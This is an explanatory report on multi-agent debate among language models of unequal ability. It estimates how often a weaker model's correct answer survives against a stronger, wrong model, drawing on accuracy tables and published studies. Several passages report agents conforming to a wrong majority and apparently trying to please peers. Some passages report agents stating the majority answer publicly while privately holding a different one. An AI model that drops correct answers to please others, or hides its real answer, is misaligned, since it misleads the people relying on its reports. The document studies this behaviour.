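# When a weaker AI model is right and a stronger one is wrong: does the right answer survive discussion?

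## What counts as correct dissent surviving, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to answer questions, write code and do other tasks in words. Developers often have several models discuss a problem, check one another's work or vote, in the hope that each will catch errors the others miss. The models are often unequal in ability, since a cheap one may work alongside an expensive one. Sometimes the weaker model has the right answer and the stronger one does not, and the team can still settle on a wrong answer.

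*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), a study of debating models, uses a sample question from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. Mark is choosing between two party venues. One costs $200 plus $5 a guest for food, and the other costs $25 a guest with food included. At how many guests do they cost the same? The answer is 10, since both venues then cost $250. In the study's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, working alone, solved 93.2% of GSM8K problems, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, solved 34.2%. Suppose (these answers are invented) that GPT-4o-mini forgets the food at the first venue, divides 200 by 25 and answers 8, while Mistral-7B answers 10.

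GPT-4o-mini is still the stronger model, because "stronger" means only that a model has the higher accuracy on the task when each model answers alone. The weaker model can be right on a question the stronger one gets wrong. In an early example, *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4 on e-CARE, a set of questions about cause and effect. ChatGPT got 81.5% right and GPT-4 got 86.0%, but both were right on only 77.3%. So ChatGPT was right and GPT-4 was wrong on roughly 4% of the questions.

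In a weak-right case, the weaker model's independent answer is right and the stronger model's is wrong. A strong-right case is the reverse. Whether a weak-right case reflects luck or a stable advantage matters for measurement. Some are probably luck. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) describes coding tasks on which a smaller model's simple patch passed the tests while a larger model's over-engineered one failed, but each model ran only once on each task, and a second run might have reversed the result. Other cases look stable. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that small models systematically beat much larger ones on 115 of 1,485 problems.

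### How a debate runs

Most of the evidence comes from multi-agent debate, a procedure that Yilun Du and colleagues proposed in 2023. In the version that Wynn and colleagues ran, usually with three agents (an agent being one running copy of a model), it goes like this:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and summarises its reasons.
2. Each agent then receives the other agents' answers and reasons, together with its own previous response. The prompt asks it to treat the others' reasoning as "additional advice", to examine all the solutions and to give an updated answer.
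3. The agents repeat the second step, now reading the revised responses. Wynn and colleagues ran two such rounds; other researchers run three or more.
4. The answer that most agents give after the last round becomes the answer of the group.

The first step is to record each model's answer before it sees any other model's response. Without that record, nobody can tell a case where the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong from a question on which they agreed.

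Studies differ in how they run the discussion and choose the group's final answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) let four models talk freely for four rounds in random speaking order. They then asked each model separately for its final answer and counted votes, breaking ties at random. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) passed questions without a majority answer to a supervisor model.

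Other procedures aim at consensus. Xiong and colleagues had two models argue in turns until one conceded or the rounds ran out. In one debate, the question was why someone who found an old yearbook while cleaning had cleaned nothing by the end of the day. ChatGPT chose "lost in fond memories". Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, chose "kept looking through things" but gave in after one exchange. ChatGPT was the weaker of the two, though only by a tenth of a percentage point on average over seven datasets. In some of the experiments, when neither model conceded, GPT-4 acted as a judge, reading the whole debate and deciding the final answer.

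A designer can also let one model, usually the strongest, make the final decision. The simplest arrangement is a one-way handoff, in which one model writes a draft and another reads it and issues the final version without giving the first a chance to reply.

### Retention, conversion and prevailing

"The right answer survived" can mean at least three things, each measured as a frequency among cases where the weaker model is right and the stronger one is wrong. Below, the vertical bar means "given that".

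- Retention = Pr(the weaker model is right at the end | it was right and the stronger model wrong at the start)
- Conversion = Pr(the stronger model is right at the end | the same start)
- Prevailing = Pr(the system's final output is right | the same start)

How much the frequencies of retention, conversion and prevailing can differ depends on how the discussion ends. If two models always talk until they agree, the three are equal, because both models finish right or both finish wrong. If the stronger model has the last word, the right answer prevails exactly when that model converts to it, whether or not the weaker model held firm. Retention is undefined in a one-way handoff. If a judge decides, the right answer can prevail even when the stronger model never changes its answer.

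When three or more members vote, all three measures can give different results. In an example with made-up numbers, a team of three faces 100 weak-right cases. A is the weaker model and starts out right. B, the stronger model, and C, a third model, both start with the same wrong answer.

| What happens by the last round | Cases | A right at the end | B right at the end | Vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
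| A holds; B and C do not move | 40 | yes | no | no |
| A holds; B comes over | 12 | yes | yes | yes |
| A holds; C comes over | 8 | yes | no | yes |
| A gives way; B and C do not move | 35 | no | no | no |
| A gives way while B and C come over | 5 | no | yes | yes |

Retention is 60%, conversion 17% and prevailing 25%. In the 40 cases of the first row, the dissenter keeps the right answer but loses the vote two to one. The last row is possible because all agents revise at the same moment. A can switch to the others' answer just as they switch to A's, so the right answer survives even though A has dropped it.

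Published measures seldom match these definitions exactly, usually because they use a different denominator. Xiong and colleagues report "dominance", the share of disagreements in which the other model gives in. This combines cases where the weaker model is right with cases where the stronger one is, so a high figure for the stronger model could reflect either good judgement or stubbornness. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, which counts "individual rescue", in which a correct minority changes the final answer, and "individual suppression", in which it fails to. Their percentages appear to be shares of all debates, though, so finding the chance that a correct minority prevails requires dividing rescues by the total of rescues and suppressions.

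Studies also differ in which answer they record, since an agent may state the majority's answer in the discussion but give a different one when asked in private. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this withholding, and distinguishes it from internalization, where the private answer changes too. An agent that withholds a right answer counts as keeping it only if the private answer is recorded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines what the model represents internally, using questions that chain two facts, such as who wrote a book and where that person was born. Agents that yield often still represent the linking fact behind their original answer while stating the majority's, though the paper notes that representing a premise is different from believing it. In this report, retention means that the agent still reports the right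 answer at the end, because a system can only use what its members report. Where researchers also asked in private, the two figures need separate labels.

### Why final accuracy is not enough

Most evaluations of debate compare accuracy before and after the discussion. During the discussion, each agent's answer can stay right, stay wrong, change from right to wrong (a harmful flip) or change from wrong to right (a helpful flip). The change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the number of helpful flips and the number of harmful ones.

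Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at the start, *h* the chance that a right answer flips and *k* the chance that a wrong one does. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *k* − *a* × *h*.

With *a* = 80%, *h* = 5% and *k* = 20%, accuracy does not change, although 8% of all answers have flipped. Comparing *h* with *k* alone would be misleading here. Wrong answers flip at four times the rate of right ones, but there were four times as many right answers to begin with, so the flips cancel out. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result in practice. Three copies of a small model scored 87.81% individually and 87.04% after debate, but in 35–40% of the cases that began in disagreement, peers persuaded a correct copy to change its verdict.

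The problem is worse for unequal models. Suppose Mistral-7B copied GPT-4o-mini every time. Its accuracy on GSM8K would rise from 34.2% to 93.2%, so the discussion would look very successful by the usual measure, but its retention would be zero. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Who Convinced Whom?* that adopting a correct peer's answer and deferring to a confident peer earn the same score. Only cases where the weaker model is right and the stronger one is wrong distinguish the two, and these are usually a small part of any test.

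The result also depends on the interval measured. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) defines flips from one round to the next, whereas retention compares the first answer with the last. Suppose that in each of two rounds, a right answer has a 10% chance of becoming wrong (a harmful flip) and a wrong answer has a 20% chance of becoming right (a helpful flip). An answer that starts right then ends right 83% of the time, which includes the 81% of cases where it never changes and the 2% where it becomes wrong and then right again. This calculation assumes constant rates, but Wynn and colleagues found that the rates change and that agents that had resisted in the first round gave way more easily in the second.

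### Reconsidering without peers

In a debate, a model sees other answers and reconsiders its own. Reconsidering can change an answer even when the model sees no others. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave a hard arithmetic test to teams of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B. A single copy answering once got 25.6% right, and the team got 58.8% after debate. When the copies revised their answers the same number of times without seeing one another's, the team got 61.0%, so the gain did not require discussion.

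Batra and colleagues address this with a reflection-only control. They reran each debate with the same questions, number of rounds and messages, but removed the peers' responses, and they report the effects of debate as differences from that run. One of their three models, Llama-3.1-8B, lost accuracy when it revised its answers alone.

Weak-right cases need this control more than most. Suppose the weaker model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and the stronger model 90%. The question becomes a weak-right case only when the weaker model happens to be right and the stronger happens to be wrong. If both then answer again from scratch, without any discussion, their chances of being right are still 30% and 90%. A researcher who mistook these second answers for the result of a debate would report low retention and high conversion, even though neither model had influenced the other. Real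 models see their own earlier answer when they revise and tend to stick to it, so the distortion should be smaller, but in the same direction. The effect of discussion on retention is therefore retention with peers minus retention without them, and the effect on conversion is calculated the same way. Wynn and colleagues compared debate with a vote on the agents' first answers, so their figures also include the effect of reconsideration alone.

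### Weaker or merely outnumbered

Much of the literature on dissent among models is about the model in the minority, which is not necessarily the weaker one. *Minority Sentinel* (2026), for example, studies when the lone answer in a two-to-one split should win, regardless of the ability of the model that gave it. In the experiments of Batra and colleagues, all three agents are copies of one model, so there is no weaker member to study. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) also uses copies of one model, and it counts flips of the group as a whole. A "collapse" is a majority that starts right and is wrong by the third round, and a "correction" is one that starts wrong and is right by then.

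When two unequal models debate each other, one is weaker but neither is outnumbered. *CRAwDAD* (2025) has DeepSeek-R1 debate Qwen3, which scored higher on the task, and counts how often each changes its answer. In a team of two GPT-4o-minis and one Mistral-7B, the weaker model is usually also outnumbered when it dissents. If it gives way, it is unclear whether the cause was the size of the majority or the quality of the opposing arguments. In a team of two Mistral-7Bs and one GPT-4o-mini, the weaker models can form the majority.

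Wu and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of being outnumbered from the effect of being the weaker model. Before every round, they record whether each agent is in the majority or the minority and whether it is right. Their statistical analysis has separate variables for strong and weak agents in the minority, but those variables leave out whether the agent was right. A clean test needs to record, for the same answer, whether it was correct, whether the weaker model gave it, and how many other agents opposed it. Results from identical copies of a model show the effect of being outnumbered. They apply to a weaker dissenter only to the extent that its lesser ability adds no further handicap, and it may well add one, since a weaker model may argue badly for a correct answer.

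## How often is the weaker model right when the stronger one is wrong?

How often a weaker model is right when a stronger one is wrong depends on whether they miss the same questions, as well as on their overall accuracy. Suppose the stronger model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the weaker one answers 700. If their errors are independent, the weaker model is right on 70 of the 100 questions the stronger one misses. If both models tend to miss the same hard questions, it may be right on only 20.

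| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 680 |
| Only the stronger model right (strong-right) | 270 | 220 |
| Only the weaker model right (weak-right) | 70 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 80 |

The two models' scores limit how many cases of each kind there can be, however their errors overlap. The stronger model makes 100 errors, so there are between 0 and 100 weak-right cases. There are always 200 more strong-right cases than weak-right ones, because the two scores differ by 200, so there are between 200 and 300 strong-right cases. In general, if the stronger model's accuracy is *s* and the weaker model's is *w*, the weak-right share of questions lies between 0 and the smaller of *w* and 1 − *s*. The strong-right share is larger by *s* − *w*.

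### When it pays the stronger model to yield

Say the stronger model adopts the weaker one's answer in a share *x* of weak-right cases and a share *y* of strong-right cases. Yielding in a weak-right case gains a right answer, and yielding in a strong-right case loses one. On questions that both models get wrong, yielding changes nothing. With independent errors, discussion therefore helps the stronger model only if

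70*x* > 270*y*,

so *x* must be more than 3.9 times *y*. With overlapping errors the condition is 20*x* > 220*y*, and *x* must be more than 11 times *y*. Even with the maximum of 100 weak-right cases, the ratio would have to exceed 3.

If errors are independent, a stronger model that yields to the weaker one in half of the weak-right cases gains 35 right answers. Yielding in 13% of the strong-right cases as well would cancel that gain. If errors overlap, the stronger model gains only 10 right answers, and yielding in 4.5% of the strong-right cases is enough to cancel them. A stronger model that yields in half of the cases of each kind loses a net 100 right answers in both columns of the table.

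Deferring to the stronger model is therefore often reasonable. If the weaker model always gives way and the stronger one never does, the pair loses every weak-right case but still gets 900 questions right. If the pair instead tossed a coin whenever exactly one model was right, it would get 800. The pair can beat 900 only if some sign distinguishes weak-right cases from strong-right ones, such as a calculation that the stronger model can check. The sign is worth acting on only if it appears at least 3.9 times as often in weak-right cases as in strong-right ones, or 11 times as often if errors overlap. Making the stronger model easier to persuade in general raises both *x* and *y*, which usually makes the pair less accurate.

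### How much real models' errors overlap

A common measure of error overlap is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions, where each answer scores 1 if wrong and 0 if right. Independent errors give a correlation of 0. In the example, the number of weak-right cases is about 70 − 137*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so the column with overlapping errors corresponds to *r* = 0.36.

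Measured values fall both above and below that. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) found an average of 0.285 among seven models on multiple-choice questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average of 0.38 on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, and 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests. In the example, these values would mean between 6 and 31 weak-right cases. The conversion is rough, because the averages include pairs with many different gaps in accuracy, but it suggests that 20 is a better guess than 70.

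Models that miss the same question often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against one third by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

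When both models give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to prompt either one to reconsider. If this happens on 60% of the 80 questions that both models miss in the overlapping column, they disagree on 272 questions. The stronger model is right on 220 of these, the weaker model is right on 20 (about 7%), and both are wrong in different ways on 32.

In larger groups of models, those that share an error can also form a majority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

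The overlap in errors seems to grow with capability. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after allowing for shared companies and architectures and similar size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, so raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and they count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its own band. Similarity rose with accuracy from band to band, and question difficulty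 explained little of the rise.

That comparison matches models of about equal ability, so it provides little direct evidence about a strong model paired with a weak one. The results of Kim and colleagues are more relevant to such pairs. The effect of accuracy was greatest when both models were accurate, so a strong model should share fewer specific mistakes with a weak model than with another strong one. Both studies also used leaderboards that are now old. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) is a small check on newer models, using 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 shared wrong answers with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than expected by chance. The evidence for Claude Opus 4.7 was weaker, but it came from only 12 questions that both Opus 4.7 and GPT-4.1 missed.

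How often only the weaker model is right also depends on how it was trained. Developers often make a small model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that when distilled models recall facts, they rarely give a right answer that the larger model misses. A team that pairs a model with its own distilled version should therefore expect few such cases.

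### Direct counts

Recent studies allow a more direct estimate for some pairs. The last column of the table below gives the number of strong-right cases for each weak-right case. The share *x* must be greater than *y* multiplied by this number.

| Weaker model / stronger model | Task | Strong-right cases per weak-right case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B / Nemotron Super 49B | Competition mathematics | 26 |
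| GPT 5.4 / Gemini 3 Flash | Recalling facts | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 / Llama 3.1 | Judging whether a document answers a search query | 3.9 |
| GPT 5.4 / Gemini 3 Flash | Judging true statements of fact | 2.1 |

The first row comes from Teng-Ruei Chen's *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026). Chen ran Llama and Nemotron Super 30 times each on 500 problems, and they averaged 76.2% and 96.1%. Chen's figures imply that if we picked one run of each model at random, Llama would be right and Nemotron wrong on about 0.8% of the problems, compared with 3% if their errors were independent. This may be partly because Nemotron is derived from the same Llama model. Llama had the higher success rate on 20 of the 500 problems, and Nemotron on 231.

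In that pair, the smaller model is the stronger one. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* that a 9-billion-parameter model was right more often than a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family, so size alone does not identify the stronger model in a team.

*The Future of Facts* compared GPT 5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash on facts such as basketball scores and music-chart positions. When exactly one model was right, it was the weaker one, GPT 5.4, in 14.9% of cases. When the models had to accept or reject a statement, that share rose to 32.2% for true statements and 28.6% for false ones. This may be partly because a weaker model is more likely to be right by luck when there are only two possible answers. For true statements, the stronger model was right about twice as often as the weaker one in these cases, which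 is close to the ratio implied by the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with GPT-4 on cause-and-effect questions.

The Llama row compares two versions of one model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 got right, while Llama 3 got wrong 21.8% of those that Llama 3.1 got right. These percentages have different denominators, but together they imply 3.9 cases where only Llama 3.1 was right for every case where only Llama 3 was. In the same study, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1 but got wrong 5.7% of the judgements that the older version got right.

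Such losses also occur on easy, familiar questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example in which the models were asked for the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, the answer marked correct, and the newer Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

### How many weak-right cases are luck?

Comparing single runs of two models overstates how many questions the weaker model is reliably better on. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) showed this with BERT, an early family of language models. In one comparison, the large version did worse than the medium-sized "base" version on 4.5% of questions and better on 7%. But two copies of the base version that differed only in the randomness in their final training gave different answers on 8%.

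Zhong and colleagues trained 50 models of each size to separate real differences from luck. The large version was truly less reliable than the smallest on at least 1–4% of questions, depending on the task. The answer key was wrong or debatable for some of these questions, so the larger model may have lost credit for a good answer, but for others the key was sound.

Current models vary between runs too. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) repeated the same test of 14 models and found that 5.37% of the results changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If that rate held for the stronger model in the 1,000-question example and its score stayed at 900, about 27 of its 100 errors would disappear on a second run, and about as many new ones would appear. Teng-Ruei Chen found that three runs of one strong model were about as likely to include a right answer as one run each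 of three different models.

By contrast, *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that models' advantages over one another were mostly stable. Nine models answered each of 5,000 questions ten times. Crediting a model only when most of its answers to a question were right hardly changed the share of questions that at least one model could answer. The two findings are compatible, because Chen's set of models included two that were already right 96% of the time, which left little for another model to add.

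### Coverage and selection

Nee and colleagues separate two conditions for a team's success, coverage and selection. Coverage is the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly alone, and selection is choosing that correct answer. For two models, coverage equals the stronger model's accuracy plus the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right. In the example, coverage is 97% with independent errors and 92% with overlapping errors.

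Seven models, from Mistral 7B to Claude Sonnet 4, answered 555 questions with four options each. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 95.3%. At least one model was right on 99.8% of the questions, so on nearly every question that Gemini missed, a less accurate model had the right answer. Taking the models' most common answer to each question gave only 88.6%, with ties counted as errors.

Nee and colleagues then built a selector that weights each model's vote by its record in the subject, estimated from other questions with known answers. It scored 96.2%. They describe this as recovering 67.7% of the gap between the vote and coverage, but most of that recovery only brings the score up to Gemini's. The selector beat Gemini by about five questions, or 0.9 of the available 4.5 percentage points. With three small models, the best model scored 78.8%, coverage was 90.3% and the selector scored 79.7%,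 so it gained less than a tenth of what was available.

Coverage on multiple-choice tests also overstates a team's ability. Seven models guessing at random among four options would together cover 87% of the questions. Josef Chen gave a group of models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. At least one model was right on every question when options were given, but all the models failed on 10 questions without them. Some of the right answers in a multiple-choice debate are therefore probably guesses that the dissenter could not defend.

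Selection is harder still when a system must choose a model before seeing any answers, a task known as routing. In Josef Chen's test on MMLU-Pro, other models were right on 80% of the questions that the best model missed. On the easier mixture, where that share was 57%, Chen tried four routers, and none achieved more than a small fraction of the possible gain. One of them, GPT-5-mini, had descriptions of every model's strengths but sent every question to the best single model. In *LLMRouterBench* (2026), when at most three candidate models could answer a question, two leading routers picked one that could only about 24% of the time.

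Sheng and Lu found that a newer, stronger model's low confidence only weakly identifies the questions that it gets wrong and its predecessor gets right. They measured how often the newer model was less confident on such a question than on one of the others, where 50% is no better than chance. On MMLU-Pro, the figure was 59–63% across all questions. It was 82–85% among questions that the older model had answered correctly, but in practice nobody knows which questions those are. The figure is probably lower on the full set because low confidence marks hard questions in general, and the older model misses many of those too.

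## How often does the weaker model's right answer prevail?

Discussion is another way to choose among the members' answers, but the members can argue for them first. No study seems to report directly how often the weaker model's right answer wins, but a few publish enough numbers for a rough estimate. By that estimate, ChatGPT's answer won on one test in 2023 in about 12% of the cases where it was right and GPT-4 was wrong. For a newer pair of reasoning models, the share may be a third or more. Plenty of data exists on larger groups, but most of it concerns models in the minority, whether or not they are weaker.

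### One weaker model against one stronger

The earliest data come from Xiong and colleagues, whose debate procedure was called FORD (short for "formal debate"). Two models first answered each question separately, with a short explanation, and then debated only the questions on which they differed. They alternated for up to six turns in total, and the weaker model went first in the unequal pairs. At each turn, a model received its opponent's argument and the question "Do you think I am more reasonable?" If neither model conceded, the final answer was the one that most of the arguments had supported.

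On e-CARE, the test about cause and effect, GPT-4 gave in to ChatGPT on 7.64% of their disagreements, and ChatGPT gave in on the other 92.36%. On PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects, GPT-4 gave in on 10.60% and ChatGPT on 89.40%. Xiong and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more likely to insist on their views, while weaker ones tend to compromise.

Dominance is measured without regard to which model was right, but the same study's accuracy figures show how often each was. Both tests offer two options, so when the models disagree, exactly one is right. On e-CARE, ChatGPT alone was right on 4.20% of the questions (about 89 of 2,122), and GPT-4 alone on 8.63% (about 183). GPT-4 was therefore right in 67% of the disagreements, but its answer prevailed in 92%.

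GPT-4 gave in on about 21 of the 272 disagreements. Even if ChatGPT was right in all of these, GPT-4 converted in at most 23% of the 89 weak-right cases. The pair's accuracy after debate was 85.96%, exactly the same as GPT-4's alone, so the concessions must have gained about as many right answers as they lost. GPT-4 therefore probably gave in on about 12% of the weak-right cases and 6% of the strong-right ones, which were twice as common. Since the debates were meant to end in agreement, 12% is a rough estimate of retention, conversion and prevailing alike.

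The PIQA results show that dominance in discussion is not necessarily a sign of good judgement. GPT-4 was right in 90% of the disagreements and prevailed in 89%, but accuracy fell from 95.21% for GPT-4 alone to 92.71% after discussion, a net loss of about 46 questions. ChatGPT was right and GPT-4 wrong on 1.74% of the questions, or about 32, so there was little to gain, and GPT-4 must have lost far more right answers than it gained.

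The PIQA figures are not fully consistent, however. According to the dominance figure, GPT-4 gave in on only about 35 questions, too few to explain the loss of 46 right answers. Perhaps the vote that settled unresolved debates accounts for the rest. If so, the vote may also have affected the e-CARE results, and the 12% estimate could be off by several points.

Xiong and colleagues also had ChatGPT debate LLaMA, an early open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. The same calculation gives quite different results for this pair. The last two columns of the table show how often the stronger model gave in.

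| Weaker / stronger model | Test | Only weaker right | Only stronger right | Gave in when weaker was right | Gave in when weaker was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT / GPT-4 | e-CARE | 4.2% | 8.6% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA / ChatGPT | e-CARE | 9.2% | 23.7% | 35% | 42% |
| LLaMA / ChatGPT | PIQA | 9.3% | 19.5% | 23% | 36% |

LLaMA's right answers prevailed against ChatGPT two or three times as often as ChatGPT's had against GPT-4, but its wrong answers prevailed even more often. On e-CARE, ChatGPT gained about 69 right answers from LLaMA and lost about 210. The pair scored 74.88%, well below the 81.53% ChatGPT scored alone and barely above the 74.25% expected from choosing between their answers at random.

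Xiong and colleagues attribute this to LLaMA's poor debating. It could not evaluate ChatGPT's arguments and mostly repeated that its own option was more plausible, which made ChatGPT waver. A weak model that rarely changes its answer can therefore have high retention, and even high conversion, without improving the team's performance.

Results with newer models are more encouraging. The questions in *CRAwDAD* also concern cause and effect, but they have formal answers. One question gives the correlation between talent and hard work among students at elite institutions and asks whether talent affects hard work. The correct answer is no, because both help applicants get in, which is enough to produce a correlation among those admitted. Working alone, the stronger model, Qwen3-32B, answered 84.16% of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the weaker, a 32-billion-parameter version of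 DeepSeek-R1, answered 78.03% correctly. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

One model, chosen at random, answers first, and the other reads its answer and looks for flaws. If the second model disagrees, the first can revise or defend its answer. If the first defends its answer, the second model's next reply becomes the final answer, even if the two still disagree.

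Debate raised Qwen3's accuracy to 89.41%, removing about a third of its errors. The cases where only DeepSeek was right cannot outnumber Qwen3's errors, so if the whole gain came from DeepSeek's right answers, those answers prevailed in at least a third of such cases. If the two models' errors were also independent, the share was at least 42%.

But errors usually overlap. With an error correlation of 0.38, which Josef Chen found on MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek alone would be right on about 6.6% of the questions. To explain the gain, its answer would have to prevail in almost 80% of those cases, even if Qwen3 never lost a right answer. That seems implausible. Some of the gain probably came from Qwen3 checking its own work, which a run without DeepSeek would test. Also, when DeepSeek spoke second and neither model gave way, the last-word rule let its right answer prevail without convincing Qwen3.

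Even so, debate helped Qwen3 but not GPT-4. The gap in ability cannot explain this, since it was slightly larger between Qwen3 and DeepSeek (6 points) than between GPT-4 and ChatGPT on e-CARE (4 points). The kind of question may matter more. Answers in *CRAwDAD* follow from a calculation in which another model can find a mistake, whereas in e-CARE a model must choose the more plausible of two everyday explanations.

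### Larger groups

A stronger model can lose influence when it debates two weaker models instead of one. When Xiong and colleagues added Davinci-003 to the debate between ChatGPT and GPT-4, GPT-4's dominance fell from 92% to 53% on e-CARE and from 89% to 60% on PIQA. The weaker models' answers prevailed more often, but many of those answers were wrong. The three models together scored 86.0% on PIQA, nine points below GPT-4 alone.

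Wynn and colleagues ran the most systematic test of mixed teams, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which date from 2023 and 2024. They tested every mix of three agents on 100 questions from each of GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects), and repeated this five times. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote before and after two rounds of debate, with the model names shortened to GPT, Llama and Mistral.

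| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
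| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 15 of the 21 comparisons. Many of the changes are small relative to the standard errors of about 1 to 4 points, but some are not. On MMLU, a group of one Llama and two Mistrals dropped from 40% to 28%, below the 34% that a single Mistral scored.

None of these figures measures retention, conversion or prevailing, because they combine weak-right cases with all the others. They do limit what could have happened, as the team of two GPTs and one Mistral shows. When both GPTs start with the same wrong answer and Mistral has the right one, the right answer can win the vote only if at least one GPT changes its answer. If the GPTs had often adopted Mistral's right answers and rarely abandoned right answers of their own, accuracy would have risen. It fell slightly on all three tests, so either the GPTs seldom adopted Mistral's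 right answers or they lost at least as many right answers as they gained.

Wynn and colleagues also counted how agents changed their answers, and found more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it, and the risk fell as more peers agreed. A weaker model that is right while both of its stronger teammates are wrong has no peer that agrees with it. This suggests that it would often abandon its answer, but a strong model can also be alone with a right answer, and the counts do not separate the two cases. The counts also track changes from one round to the next, not from the first answer to the last.

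Weaker models were not always more likely to abandon a right answer. On GSM8K, Llama was far more likely than GPT or Mistral to make a harmful flip, from a right answer to a wrong one, although its accuracy lies between theirs. If this likelihood is a share of all answers and not just of right ones, Mistral's may be low partly because it was right on only a third of the questions and so had fewer right answers to lose.

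Wynn and colleagues suspected that agents might be trying to please one another, so they promised the agents a reward for each correct answer. Switches from right answers to wrong ones did not become significantly rarer, and in many cases they became more common.

### Does a weak model hold out against a wrong majority?

Wu and colleagues come closer to measuring what happens to dissenters, using logic puzzles. Each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, and Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth. Olivia says that exactly one of Rachel and Violet is telling the truth. Rachel's and Violet's statements must be both true or both false, so Olivia's is false and she cannot be a knight. With one more statement and a hint that there is exactly one spy, a careful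 solver can work out that Olivia is the knave.

Each agent first assigns every role on its own. The agents then discuss one character at a time, and each revises its whole solution after every discussion. One team consisted of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, from strongest to weakest. Wu and colleagues sorted the agents by whether they were right and whether they were in the majority before each round, then checked whether each was right at the end of the round.

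Agents that started in a right majority almost always stayed right, in over 97% of cases for every model. Those that started in a wrong majority did much worse:

| Model | Right at the end of the round after starting in a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (in one of its teams) | 3.6% |

The 3.6% is how often a weak model corrects its own mistake when at least one teammate shares it, not how often it keeps a right answer against a wrong majority. Wu and colleagues describe these agents as "facing an incorrect majority", but according to the caption of their chart, the agents belong to that majority, so they start out wrong. Suppose (again with invented answers) that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-Flash both take Olivia for the spy, while GPT-4.1-mini correctly takes her for the knave. The first two count as agents in a wrong majority,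 and GPT-4.1-mini counts as a right minority, which is a separate category.

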